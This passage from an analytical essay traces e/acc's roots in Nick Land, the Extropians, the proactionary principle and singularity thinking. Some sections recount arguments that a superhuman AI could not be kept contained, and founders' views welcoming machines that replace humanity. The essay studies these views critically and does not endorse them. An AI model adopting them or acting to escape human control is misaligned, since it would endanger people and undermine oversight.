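| Opening: accelerationism is "simply the self-awareness of capitalism" | The same sentence, followed by the same quotation from *Anti-Oedipus* | Word for word |
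| Point 1: preserve "the light of consciousness" | The process has "no conceivable meaning beside self-amplification" | Opposed |
| Point 2: technology and markets are gaining power | Commerce and industry "mutually excite each other" | Same idea, different words |
| Point 3: nobody can stop this | Modernity has had "a brake failure" | Same idea, different words |
| Point 6: technology makes it easier to end all conscious life | Nothing similar | New |
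| Point 7: deterritorialisation makes society unstable | Deterritorialization is accelerationism's only real subject | Same term, but swarthy treats it as a hazard |
| Point 8: whoever first controls AI will have immense influence | Humanity is not the master of the process | Opposed |
| Before point 9: "We have to do something", and a reply | The same 22 words | Word for word, but without Land's ending |
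| Point 9: humans have agency right now | "Events increasingly just happen" | Opposed |
| Point 10: make the technocapital singularity as likely as possible | Neither "technocapital" nor "singularity" appears | Land's phrase, but from the 1990s |

The second passage swarthy copied shows most clearly how he changed Land's meaning. In Land's essay, humanity finally notices what is happening and announces that it has to do something. Land has accelerationism reply, "You're finally saying that now?" and suggest that perhaps people ought to get started. He adds that in its colder forms, the ones that win, accelerationism "tends to laugh". Land was mocking people who had left it too late. Swarthy replaced the line about laughter with his ninth point, in capitals, which turned the rest of the passage into a call to action.

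The essay cannot have been swarthy's only source, since he must have found "technocapital singularity" elsewhere. He also paired "deterritorialisation" with "reterritorialisation", a word Land did not use in 2017. He spelled both with an "s" but wrote "maximize" with a "z", which hints that he copied the terms from a British text. This slight evidence suggests that he had looked at two or three things by or about Land, and perhaps no more.

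Know Your Meme's copy shows no credit to Land beside the borrowed lines. In the original layout, Swarthy may have set them off as quotations or linked to the essay, as he did with the tweets by Musk and his friends. Either way, anyone who knew accelerationist writing would probably have recognised the borrowed lines.

### Beff's footnote and Verdon's hyperstition

The July notes contain much less of Land. Beff did not quote him or mention deterritorialisation. His footnote attributes the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Land's "original founding text for accelerationism", but it's hard to say which text he meant. Land's 1990s papers came well before the word "accelerationism", and his 2017 essay came nearly a decade after it. Judging by the remark, Beff seems to have known Land more by reputation than from his books. He may have been thinking of "Meltdown", or repeating something he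 had heard in conversation.

Land is also absent from the story that Beff told about himself in the March 2023 Space that diyhpl.us transcribed. Beff said the founders came together over a shared dislike of the "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control other people's lives.

Verdon has since taken up hyperstition, another of the CCRU's subjects. His 2026 interview on Manifold includes an almost 20-minute segment titled "Hyperstition vs AI Doom". The title implies that optimists and doomers are competing to tell the story that will come true. His earlier description of e/acc as a memetic weapon also fits the concept.

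The parallel is good, but it is weak evidence about e/acc's origins. An interview in 2026 cannot show what Verdon had read in 2022, and advertisers and revivalist preachers also describe a future in order to bring it about. Others had also borrowed the idea before him. According to *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, Williams named the CCRU as the source of accelerationist ideas about fiction.

### What the founders changed

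Swarthy seems to contradict Land outright on human agency, though Land's more recent remarks make the gap look narrower. Lê suggested to him that people are on a track they cannot leave, but that politics lets them travel along it faster or slower. Land answered that Lê had it "exactly right" and compared the problem to Calvinism, in which God has already settled the outcome but believers must still decide how to act. This is close to swarthy's account of a force that nobody can stop, though humans can affect when the turning point comes.

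Land and Swarthy still disagree about how much the choice matters. Land told Lê that providence was the stronger side, and he told Sobchak in 2025 that the only agency left was "listening to what's happening and cooperating with it". Swarthy thought that whoever set the parameters of AI would shape the future of consciousness, which gives people a larger role than Land does.

A deeper change was in the purpose of acceleration. Lê, whose account Land largely accepted, describes capitalism as a reversal of means and ends. Suppose two firms each earn 10% a year on their capital. The first reinvests 80% of its profits in better machinery and spends the rest on its owners' comfort, while the second reinvests only 20%. After 30 years the first will be about ten times its original size and the second less than twice. Competition rewards owners who treat production as the goal, whatever they originally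 wanted and whether or not they believe growth is good. Beff accepted this kind of selection but said its purpose was to spread consciousness through the universe, which Land had denied.

Both men then needed some assurance about the minds the process would produce. Many AI-safety researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal, even a worthless one such as turning all matter into paperclips. According to Southey on Manifold, Land rejects this thesis and thinks that no mind really has final goals, only a chain of means, and that greater intelligence brings higher values. Southey finds the argument contentious and says practically nobody else defends it.

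In Beff's notes, the claim that "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones serves the same purpose as Land's claim. But it offers less protection, because a conscious machine might still want nothing but paperclips.

Southey also says that e/acc differs from Land because it wants acceleration "for the benefit of humans". That is true of the movement's later supporters, but it does not describe the founding texts very well. Beff called loyalty to the human form "counter-productive" and compared it to geocentrism. In October 2022, a Twitter user complained that an e/acc supporter at a party had said the movement's point was to let the robots win, "murder us and explore the galaxy without us". The story is second-hand and the teller was making fun of e/acc, but it suggests that some early members held a view similar to Land's.

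Optimism about human prospects also seems to have come later. The word "optimism" does not appear in the July notes or in what survives of swarthy's post. Bayeslord was apprehensive, and swarthy worried about extinction. Beff was hopeful about civilisation in general, and by early 2023 he was presenting e/acc as a cure for gloom. Land does not think in these terms. "The acceleration isn't progress," he told Sobchak. "It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." He meant that institutions were falling apart faster than anyone could understand. Beff, by contrast, sees producing entropy as part of how living things thrive.

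The move from French philosophy to physics probably had its largest effect on who would listen. An engineer could follow Beff's notes without knowing what deterritorialization was, and could join e/acc without coming across "The Dark Enlightenment". The move also changed the case against regulators. Land thought governments had run out of time to decide. Beff's objection was that they lacked the information and models to decide well, which implies that more time would not help them.

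### What other accelerationists made of it

Colquhoun still identifies as an accelerationist and is scathing about e/acc. In late 2023 Garry Tan, a technology investor and early employee of the data company Palantir, complained that a YouTube video about accelerationism had misrepresented the movement. "Technological optimism is at the core of e/acc," he wrote. He added that he was a moderate Democrat and that the movement was nonpartisan and wanted as much "human abundance" as possible. On Xenogothic, Colquhoun took this as a confession that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism", which had removed the revolutionary feeling that earlier accelerationists shared and left only support for the market.

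The criticism fits Tan, but it is too strict a test of whether e/acc descends from Land. Colquhoun wants accelerationists to hope for something beyond capitalism, and according to the same post, Land had no such hope. E/acc's lack of that hope therefore doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

Noys, writing in November 2025, saw more continuity between Land and e/acc. He thought e/acc borrowed from Land and science fiction, and took it as a sign of the "strength and persistence of right accelerationism". In William Gibson's novels, corporations that seem to have become living things are part of the nightmare, and Noys observed that e/acc presents them as something to hope for. His view fits the founding texts better than Colquhoun's, although he has opposed accelerationism from the start, which gives him some reason to see its worst form surviving. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist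 theology*, also counts e/acc as part of the accelerationist tradition and calls it the most visible strand today.

In his Aeon essay of June 2026, Lê argued that the terrorists and the technologists "both have it wrong". He reads Land's whole career as an attack on human narcissism, the belief that the universe revolves around people and their values. On this reading, Land could support revolution against capitalism around 1988 and capitalism itself by 1993 because he was looking for whatever would humble humanity most. A movement that promises technology will solve people's problems has therefore, in Lê's view, completely misunderstood him.

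Lê knows Land's work very well, but his evidence about e/acc comes mainly from Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023, in which machines work for people. He does not discuss swarthy's post or the July notes, in which something else may replace humans. His charge that e/acc misreads Land is therefore strong against Andreessen but weaker against Beff.

Land did not mention e/acc in either interview, but he did tell Lê whom he would count as an ally. They were discussing a group of communists who want to speed up capitalism because they expect it to make human labour unnecessary. Land thought the communists were wrong about where the process would lead, but said he was their "brother" if they recommended acceleration. This very generous test ignores what people hope to achieve by going faster, so he would have to welcome Beff, and presumably Tan as well.

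### Descent, dilution or a borrowed name?

Swarthy worked directly from Land's words and built on them in his post. Without Land's contribution, the post would lose its opening, the passage that leads into its ninth point, the word "technocapital" and the phrase in its tenth point that defines e/acc. It would still contain a wish to protect consciousness and some worries about technology, which many effective altruists would agree with.

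Removing Land's ideas from Beff's notes would take out a footnote and the name of the final state, but it would not change the argument from thermodynamics to free markets. Land's influence on the notes is real but secondary, and may have come largely through swarthy.

Swarthy and Beff kept Land's account of how the process works but replaced his view of what it is for, and swarthy also gave people a part in deciding how it ends. "Dilution" does not describe either text very well, because a diluted doctrine keeps the same goal. The word fits what happened in 2023 better, when supporters such as Tan dropped the successor minds and kept the enthusiasm for technology. Tan's version of e/acc took very little from Land apart from its name.

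## What does e/acc owe to transhumanism and the Extropians?

In the 1990s the Extropians were already arguing for free markets, thinking machines, settlement of space and an end to gloom about technology. E/acc's founders wanted all of this in 2022, but neither the July notes nor the March 2023 Space mentions the Extropians or their leader, Max More. The best clue to a connection is the name of Verdon's company, Extropic.

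### Transhumanism before the Extropians

Transhumanist hopes are much older than the word. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, who wondered whether medicine could keep lengthening human life without a fixed limit. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term in his 1957 essay "Transhumanism". He thought humanity could transcend itself by realising new possibilities of its nature, and he expected people to remain human as they did so.

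The Iranian-American writer Fereidoun M. Esfandiary (1930–2000) had more radical hopes. He renamed himself FM-2030 because he would turn 100 in 2030 and expected people to have conquered death by about then. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, repeats an account that Esfandiary first used the word "transhuman" in 1966, while teaching in New York. He applied it to people whose technology and way of life were already moving them towards something beyond humanity. By 1989 he was predicting that people would replace their bodies with synthetic ones better suited to space.

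### Max More and *Extropy*

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, he looked for superhuman powers in the occult as a teenager, found no evidence that any of it worked, and turned to science. He studied at Oxford, moved to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate in philosophy, and changed his surname as a reminder to keep improving. In Los Angeles he met FM-2030 and a fellow graduate student, Tom W. Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow.

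Morrow came up with the word "extropy", though Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* traces it to a 1983 Star Trek novel by Diane Duane. In autumn 1988 he and More printed 50 copies of the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. *Reason* names the cryptographer Ralph Merkle and the physicist Richard Feynman as early subscribers, but Feynman had died that February.

A small Californian subculture formed around the magazine. Its members had a logo of five arrows spiralling outwards, a shared house called Nextropia, and a handshake that ended with both people's arms pointing upwards. More, Morrow and FM-2030 founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, or in 1992 by Hughes's account. The institute held its first conference in 1994 and closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission essentially complete.

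### Who met on the mailing list?

Most Extropians never met in person. They knew each other through an email list that began in 1991 and attracted thousands of subscribers over the next decade. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist whom Turing Church quotes, remembered "a lot of bright, bickering types discussing the long-run future". Hughes reports that some women left because of the bickering. In a poll of the list in early 2002, more than 80% of respondents were male, more than half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

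In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More named some participants in the Extropians' mailing list, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Hal Finney, a programmer who promoted electronic cash in *Extropy* in 1993. More credits Finney and other Extropians with creating Bitcoin, which is possible but unproven. He also says that the novelist Charles Stross took the ideas in *Accelerando* from years of reading the list.

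These people make it hard to say what would count as Extropian influence on e/acc. Someone on Twitter in 2022 could have picked up Extropian ideas from a Stross novel, from cryptocurrency enthusiasts or from LessWrong, without ever hearing of More.

### Extropy and boundless expansion

More set out the group's beliefs in *The Extropian Principles*, which he kept revising. The 1996 version defined extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". It is not a literal measure, since nobody could add up vitality and opportunity. In *Principles of Extropy* (2003), More said that extropy was a metaphor and "not meant as a real entity or force".

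The 1996 version had five principles:

- **Boundless expansion** meant removing every limit on intelligence, lifespan and human possibilities, and moving out into the universe.
- **Self-transformation** meant improving one's own mind, character and body, with technology where it helps.
- **Dynamic optimism** meant acting on hopeful expectations.
- **Intelligent technology** meant using science to overcome limits that nature imposes.
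- **Spontaneous order** meant relying on voluntary cooperation and markets instead of central direction.

More did not think scarce resources would stop the expansion. If copper runs short, its price rises, so people recycle it, use less or find a substitute. He also thought space would provide far more energy and materials. Beff looks to space too in the July notes, where he says most free energy "lies outwards".

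More and Beff disagree about faith. More called optimism and "passive faith" incompatible, because people who expect an outside force to solve their problems stop working on them. Beff writes that e/acc "is about having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". He also wants people to work hard at that process, so his faith is hardly passive, but he still places it in something larger than any individual.

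### Spontaneous order

More took the idea of spontaneous order from Hayek. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) explains it as order that nobody designed. A language is one example, since its speakers settle its grammar without a plan, whereas engineers plan every part of a car for a purpose. More thought both kinds of order useful, but wanted society as a whole to be spontaneously ordered, with many planned organisations inside it.

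He gave several reasons why a central planner would fail. A good shopkeeper often cannot put what she knows into words, so she cannot report it to a planner. Official statistics arrive late and then need correcting, by which time the economy has changed. Prices avoid both problems. If frost destroys a coffee crop, the price goes up and people drink less coffee, whether or not they have heard about the frost.

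Max More saw the same pattern in evolution, the brain and neural networks. He also admired a proposal by Eric Drexler and the programmer Mark Miller for computer programs that would bid against each other for memory. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that discoveries in complexity theory supported his economics. Like More, Beff moves from evolution to markets and intelligence, and uses science to defend the market.

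The language is also sometimes similar. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) recommended trying many solutions to a social problem at once and called this "social parallel processing". Beff describes society in computing terms too, but so did Land in the 1990s, so the habit may not have come from the Extropians.

More and Beff disagree about what the market is for. More thinks it has no purpose of its own, which is why people with very different purposes can all use it. Beff also wants people to be free to experiment, but he gives the process a direction, towards a larger and more intelligent civilisation. A society that chose to stay small and content would not have failed by More's account, but it would be losing the competition by Beff's.

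### How the politics softened

The 1996 Principles described humanity as evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a network of independent agents trading with one another. *Extropian Principles 3.0* dropped this passage two years later. In October 1998 More told the mailing list that he had replaced the principle of Spontaneous Order with one called Open Society, which favoured the rule of law and could accommodate many kinds of non-authoritarian government. The new version also stated that Extropians "do not pursue technological advance for its own sake".

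Hughes attributes the change partly to outside pressure. Critics had accused the Extropians of selfishness and elitism, and European transhumanists were organising a less libertarian association. But he dates the new version to 2000, and the document is from 1998. In a message to the list in 1996, a year before Bostrom organised the rival association, More was already planning to replace Spontaneous Order with "Self-Ownership", which is hardly less libertarian. The pressure may explain his final choice, but he had wanted to change the principle anyway.

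The July notes are closer to the earlier, more libertarian version, although they contain no attack on democracy.

### The proactionary principle

More says he created the proactionary principle to oppose the "disastrous precautionary principle". In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a weak form of the precautionary principle: a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious environmental harm. Under stronger versions, nobody may introduce a technology until they have shown it is safe. More wanted people to weigh the harm a restriction would do against the harm it would prevent, and to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction.

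The principle dates from the Extropy Institute's last years. The institute held an online Vital Progress Summit in 2004, and the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ has kept the plan for it. The organisers hoped to produce one reply to the precautionary principle and another to "Beyond Therapy", a report in which President George W. Bush's bioethics council had questioned human enhancement.

Drug approval is a good test of the two principles, because More had wanted to abolish the US Food and Drug Administration since at least 1991. He blamed its restrictions for many thousands of early deaths a year. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a new drug would save 2,000 of them. The drug has a 10% chance of having a hidden side effect that would kill 5,000 patients a year and take doctors two years to notice. A further three-year trial would reveal the side effect before the drug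 went on sale.

If the drug is safe, selling it now saves 6,000 lives over the three years. If it is unsafe, it causes a net 3,000 deaths a year until doctors withdraw it, or 6,000 in all.

| Decision | Drug is safe (90%) | Hidden side effect (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 6,000 lives saved | 6,000 lives lost | 4,800 lives saved |
| Wait three years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator following a strong precautionary principle would not yet allow sales of a drug whose manufacturer has not ruled out a fatal side effect. The proactionary principle favours allowing sales now, perhaps with close monitoring so that doctors notice any problem sooner. In 1991, Max More would have gone further and let each patient decide.

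The answer changes if the danger extends beyond the patients. Suppose the treatment is a live virus, with a 99% chance of working safely and a 1% chance of escaping and killing a million people. Selling it now would save an expected 5,940 lives but cause an expected 10,000 deaths, so waiting is better even under the proactionary principle. Patients also cannot consent on their neighbours' behalf. More himself said the freedom to experiment ends where it interferes with other people's freedom.

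Someone could therefore accept More's principle and still want to slow AI down, if they think AI is more like the virus than the pill. Verdon believes the danger is close to zero, so for him AI is clearly like the pill. The proactionary principle cannot settle which of them is right, because people must estimate the danger before they can apply it.

In the March 2023 Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, Andreessen attacked the precautionary principle and said the European Union had built it into its regulations. Bayeslord joked that a future regulator would leave algorithms "stuck in phase 3 trials for a billion dollars". Neither mentioned More's alternative. They could have made these arguments without reading it, since economists had complained for decades about the harm done by delaying drugs, and More cited Milton Friedman on the subject.

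### What connects e/acc to the Extropians?

The Extropians used the word "extropic" long before Verdon founded his company, Extropic. Max More defined it in 2003 as "actions, qualities, or outcomes that embody or further extropy", and he now writes a newsletter called *Extropic Thoughts*. The word is rare, but Verdon, as a physicist with transhumanist interests, could easily have come across it.

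The name "Extropic" probably echoes the Extropians, but it is weaker evidence of borrowing than "technocapital singularity", a phrase that two people are unlikely to have coined independently. Verdon designs computers around thermodynamics and might have arrived at "extropic" as the opposite of "entropic". Duane's novel shows that people outside More's circle could think of "extropy" too. The name also rhymes with that of Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021. The passages from Extropic's funding announcement that Turing Church quotes describe the technology but don't explain the name.

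Verdon said in the Space that he had his "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" before he created his anonymous accounts and met bayeslord. If he remembered correctly, he brought these ideas to e/acc. He could have got them from many places, and he named no author, group or mailing list as a source.

Giulio Prisco discovered extropy in the 1990s and has called himself an Extropian ever since. In December 2023, soon after Forbes identified Verdon, he wrote on Turing Church that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". He thought e/acc covered everything that Extropians had debated by email, from nanotechnology to mind uploading and space. He read the July notes and mostly agreed with them, although he suspected that explaining life and consciousness would need new physics.

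Prisco knew the Extropians well, so the kinship he sees between them and e/acc deserves some weight. But his idea of kinship is broad. In the same post he relates extropy to cosmism and to the Italian futurists of the early twentieth century, and calls e/acc a new instance of the spirit they share. That comparison isn't evidence that Verdon had studied the Italian futurists.

The site that transcribed the Space, diyhpl.us, also hosts an archive of the Extropian list and has an invitation to join a group called hplusroadmap ("H+" is a common abbreviation for transhumanism). At least one person from the transhumanist world was therefore listening to e/acc's founders by early 2023. That was nine months after they began, too late for this contact to have shaped the founding texts.

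The political resemblance between e/acc and the Extropians is weak evidence of influence. Both movements hold that society is too complex for experts to run, but Hayek said so before either of them, and many libertarian programmers would agree. Verdon most likely absorbed transhumanist ideas that the Extropians had helped to spread, and he may have borrowed a word from them. No founder says in the July notes or the Space that e/acc owes them anything more.

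### Entropy as enemy or achievement

The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as "devoted to fighting entropy and all that doomy stuff" about limited resources and the heat death of the universe. Beff seems to take the other side in his notes, where he writes that having more living things that turn free energy into entropy faster is thermodynamically "more optimal".

The two positions are compatible as physics, as a freezer shows. To freeze a kilogram of water that is already at 0°C, a freezer has to remove about 334,000 joules of heat, which lowers the water's entropy by about 1,220 joules per kelvin. If the freezer uses 100,000 joules of electricity, it releases 434,000 joules of heat into the kitchen, which at 20°C raises the kitchen's entropy by about 1,480 joules per kelvin. Total entropy rises by about 260 joules per kelvin, even though the ice is more orderly than the water was.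 Living things also keep themselves in order by producing entropy elsewhere, so an Extropian who wants more life must accept more entropy somewhere.

The Extropians and Beff disagree about what to value. A better freezer might make the same ice with half the electricity and raise total entropy by only about 90. An Extropian would prefer the better freezer, while Beff's remark about what is "more optimal", taken literally, favours the wasteful one. He would presumably buy the better freezer too, since he wants energy to serve a growing civilisation, but then entropy is an unwanted by-product of pursuing his goal rather than the goal itself.

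More told the Ottawa Citizen that Extropians should care about the environment because they expected to be around to live in it. By the same reasoning, people who hope to live for ever should want to conserve the universe's free energy, which will support a civilisation for longer if used slowly. Beff wants civilisation to find and use energy on ever larger scales. He could answer that a bigger civilisation will reach supplies that a frugal one never would.

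The two movements also justify their values differently. In 1989 More wrote that Extropian philosophy "does not look outside us to a superior alien force for inspiration". His principles listed what he and his friends wanted, under a name borrowed loosely from physics. Beff asks people to follow the "will of the universe" and offers thermodynamics as evidence of what that will is. More's approach has less authority behind it, but he doesn't have to explain why people should base their values on a physical tendency.

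### Was transhumanism tied to biology?

In the July notes, Beff contrasts e/acc with transhumanism, which he presents as loyal to the biological body. He says that treating transhumanism as the only moral path is "awfully anthropocentric". This is a poor description of the Extropians. The 1996 Principles looked forward to uploading, the "migration of personality from biological bodies into superior embodiments". Max More had written in 1991 that many people might eventually move their minds into new hardware, though he expected most to keep a human appearance at first. FM-2030 had also predicted synthetic bodies.

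Some Extropians cared as little about the human species as Beff does. Hans Moravec, whom Hughes describes as a member of the institute's board, gave the main speech about how robots would replace people at their first conference. Moravec told the critic Mark Dery that it hardly mattered what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, when Dery objected to comparing the poorest people with failed species of reptile, Moravec said he would make that comparison.

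Beff's description fits other transhumanists better. Huxley wanted people to remain human. In the comments on the LessWrong post *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, one reader accepts the proactionary principle but rejects the e/acc label, partly because they think a mind's physical material might matter. That reader would refuse to be uploaded without first doing a reversible test of artificial neurons.

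Most Extropians differed from Beff over who should survive, a question that has little to do with biology. More's posthumans were "persons of unprecedented physical, intellectual, and psychological capacity", and he hoped to become one. Beff's posthumanism requires only that intelligence and consciousness continue in some form. If conscious machines replaced everyone now alive and filled the galaxy, that would fully meet Beff's stated goal, but More would lose what he most wanted, since neither he nor anyone he knew would be there.

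Beff probably aimed his remark about anthropocentrism at particular opponents, since it appears in a list of replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the best-known people who warned about AGI, had both taken part in the Extropian mailing list, and Bostrom commented on drafts of the 1998 Principles. E/acc's opponents therefore have a better documented descent from the Extropians than e/acc does.

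## Where do the singularity and the cosmic ambitions come from?

E/acc's founders took the phrase "technocapital singularity" from Land, but most people use "singularity" to mean a runaway improvement in machine intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for that in 1965. In 2000 Yudkowsky, now e/acc's best-known opponent, founded an institute to bring about such a singularity. The movement's plans for space are harder to trace. Verdon has mentioned cosmism, but he takes his measure of progress from a Soviet astronomer who was searching for extraterrestrial civilizations.

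### The intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
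4. Those machines could do the same, which would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The fourth step follows from the third only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. The fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as capable as the original. But designers may find the easy improvements first. If each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines never become more than about 21% better than the original, however many generations there are. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky studied how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and called this an open problem.

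Good wanted such a machine built early but also kept under control. The website organism.earth quotes him as saying that human survival "depends on the early construction" of one. But Good (1959) had already warned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion might lead to utopia or to extermination, and that people must give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Accelerationists and AI-safety researchers could therefore both quote him in support. According to the writer James Barrat, Good decided in the 1990s that he should probably have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

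The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for the event. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation by the 1950s, apparently about technological progress in general. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) reserved it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four ways this could happen: a computer might "wake up", a large computer network might "wake up", people might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

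Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. Advances in automation give such an economic and military advantage that a country which banned them would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". He also did not think people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have nearly two years to plan for each minute of theirs. Strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable, so competitors would choose machines without them.

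Vinge thought the singularity could turn out "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. But he added that people start the process, as a small disturbance starts an avalanche, and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". Swarthy's founding post also combines an unstoppable process with human agency. On this point swarthy is closer to Vinge than to Land, though there is no evidence that he had read Vinge.

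Vinge's paper dates from the same year as Land's "Machinic Desire". Both men used Moravec's *Mind Children* and Cairns-Smith's theory that life began on crystals. Land took the theory as a picture of replacement, while Vinge hoped it might be a precedent for people growing into something greater. Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, computer hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines. Land's only comparable test was his date of 2012.

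### How Yudkowsky changed sides

A writer called Mark Plus coined "singularitarianism", according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed the term to people who wanted greater-than-human intelligence and worked to create it, rather than merely expecting it. He wrote that he first read the word "singularity" in a passage by Vinge, and he named transhumanism and Extropianism as his movement's intellectual heritage.

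The surviving text is a revision from April 2001, and much of it resembles e/acc. Yudkowsky thought humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". He expected someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence. He considered nanotechnology, meaning machines built molecule by molecule, the most likely superweapon and believed it would lead to a short global war. He wanted the superintelligence to come first because it could at least have a conscience.

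He also argued against waiting, because about 150,000 people died every day and a superintelligence might save them. On that figure, a year's delay would mean up to 55 million deaths. He opposed bans even on nanotechnology, because he thought they would leave its development to rogue states and terrorists and encourage politicians to regulate AI next. Suppressing technologies to guide the future, he wrote, was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". But he supported stopping the spread of dangerous technologies that already existed, such as nuclear weapons.

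Yudkowsky went further than Beff in one respect. He considered a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, and thought people might still share the goal of bringing it about. It seemed to him less pointless to die creating something better than to die of old age.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Truthdig quotes its stated mission as "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". He had already drafted a programme, *The Plan to Singularity*, which set a target date of 2010 and explained why 2005 would be better.

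His case for speed depended on an assumption about ethics. He recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that such ethics would mean kindness and love. By April 2001 he still thought a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness to a human. He was also working on what he called "Friendly AI", meaning AI deliberately designed to be benevolent.

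Over the next few years he gave up this assumption. If intelligence does not bring good values, an AI that programmers build in a hurry will probably have bad ones, and building it sooner only makes the disaster come sooner. The institute turned from hastening AI to studying its dangers, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, who once hoped to finish the research by 2010, now wants a ban on it.

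So e/acc's chief opponent once held much of its position. His change of mind shows which premise the dispute depends on, and Beff's notes contain little in defence of that premise. It does not refute e/acc's position, since he could have been right the first time.

The young Yudkowsky and Beff also differed over why anyone should want a singularity. Yudkowsky insisted that it was a natural event that people would cause by technical means. He welcomed anyone who thought it humanity's "inevitable destiny" for moral reasons, "as long as you keep quiet about it". Beff's appeal to the "will of the universe" is close to the view Yudkowsky wanted them to keep to themselves. Yudkowsky also expected committed people to plan the right machine, rather than relying on markets to produce it.

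Nothing suggests that e/acc's founders, who knew Yudkowsky as a pessimist, worked from the *Principles*, so the overlap is only a resemblance.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He also called himself a singularitarian, but used the word more loosely than Yudkowsky. He based his case on long-run trends, claiming that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. As evidence, he plotted a century of growth in the computing power that $1,000 could buy.

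Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. On that assumption, the twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil gave a figure of 20,000, which is roughly the total if each decade is counted at the speed it reaches by its end. He dated the singularity to 2045 and expected people to merge with their machines instead of losing to them. After that, intelligence would spread outwards until the universe "wakes up".

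An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so 2045 is the date by which Kurzweil thought change would be too great to follow. Land's timeline, in which each interval was half the last, did reach infinity, in 2012. Good's argument requires only a machine that can improve on itself enough to keep going, not any particular curve.

| | Good and Vinge | Kurzweil | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | The design of intelligent machines | Information technology as a whole | Commerce and industry, each driving the other |
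| What becomes superintelligent | Usually a machine; for Vinge, perhaps a network or an enhanced person | People merged with machines | Capital |
| Expected date | Before 2001 (Good); 2005 to 2030 (Vinge) | 2045 | 2012 |
| Role of people | Build the first machine and try to set its course | Become the superintelligence | Host the process until it no longer needs them |

E/acc's founding texts use Land's version of the singularity but give the process a purpose. In the July notes, Beff treats civilisation itself as becoming more intelligent, with markets as its way of thinking. His argument does not involve a single self-improving machine.

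Torres defines the technocapital singularity differently, as the "asymptotic limit" of extracting free energy and turning it into utility. This definition combines two separate statements by Beff, who applies "asymptotic limit" to the "dynamical adaptation process" and mentions free energy in his next point, about the will of the universe. Torres also derives e/acc's concept from singularitarianism, but Land used "technocapital singularity" in print seven years before Yudkowsky published his *Principles*. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky does complain about "technocapitalist philosophies", which he thought had overreacted to communism, but he does not connect the word with the singularity.

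Beff's "asymptotic limit" is hard to interpret. A curve can approach a ceiling without reaching it, as the series 50, 75, 87.5 approaches 100. Or it can grow without bound as a date approaches. If t is in years, 100/(10 − t) is 10 at the start, 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and has no finite value at ten. Beff gives neither a ceiling nor a date. He expects civilisation to grow at "grander and grander scales", but a civilisation that simply keeps growing has no asymptotic limit, so he may just have meant the far future.

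Yudkowsky had complained about this kind of looseness in a 2000 letter to a programmers' magazine, which he reposted to a mailing list the next year. By his account, "singularity" first described a mathematical function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future. Popular writers, he said, had since gone back to using it for infinities.

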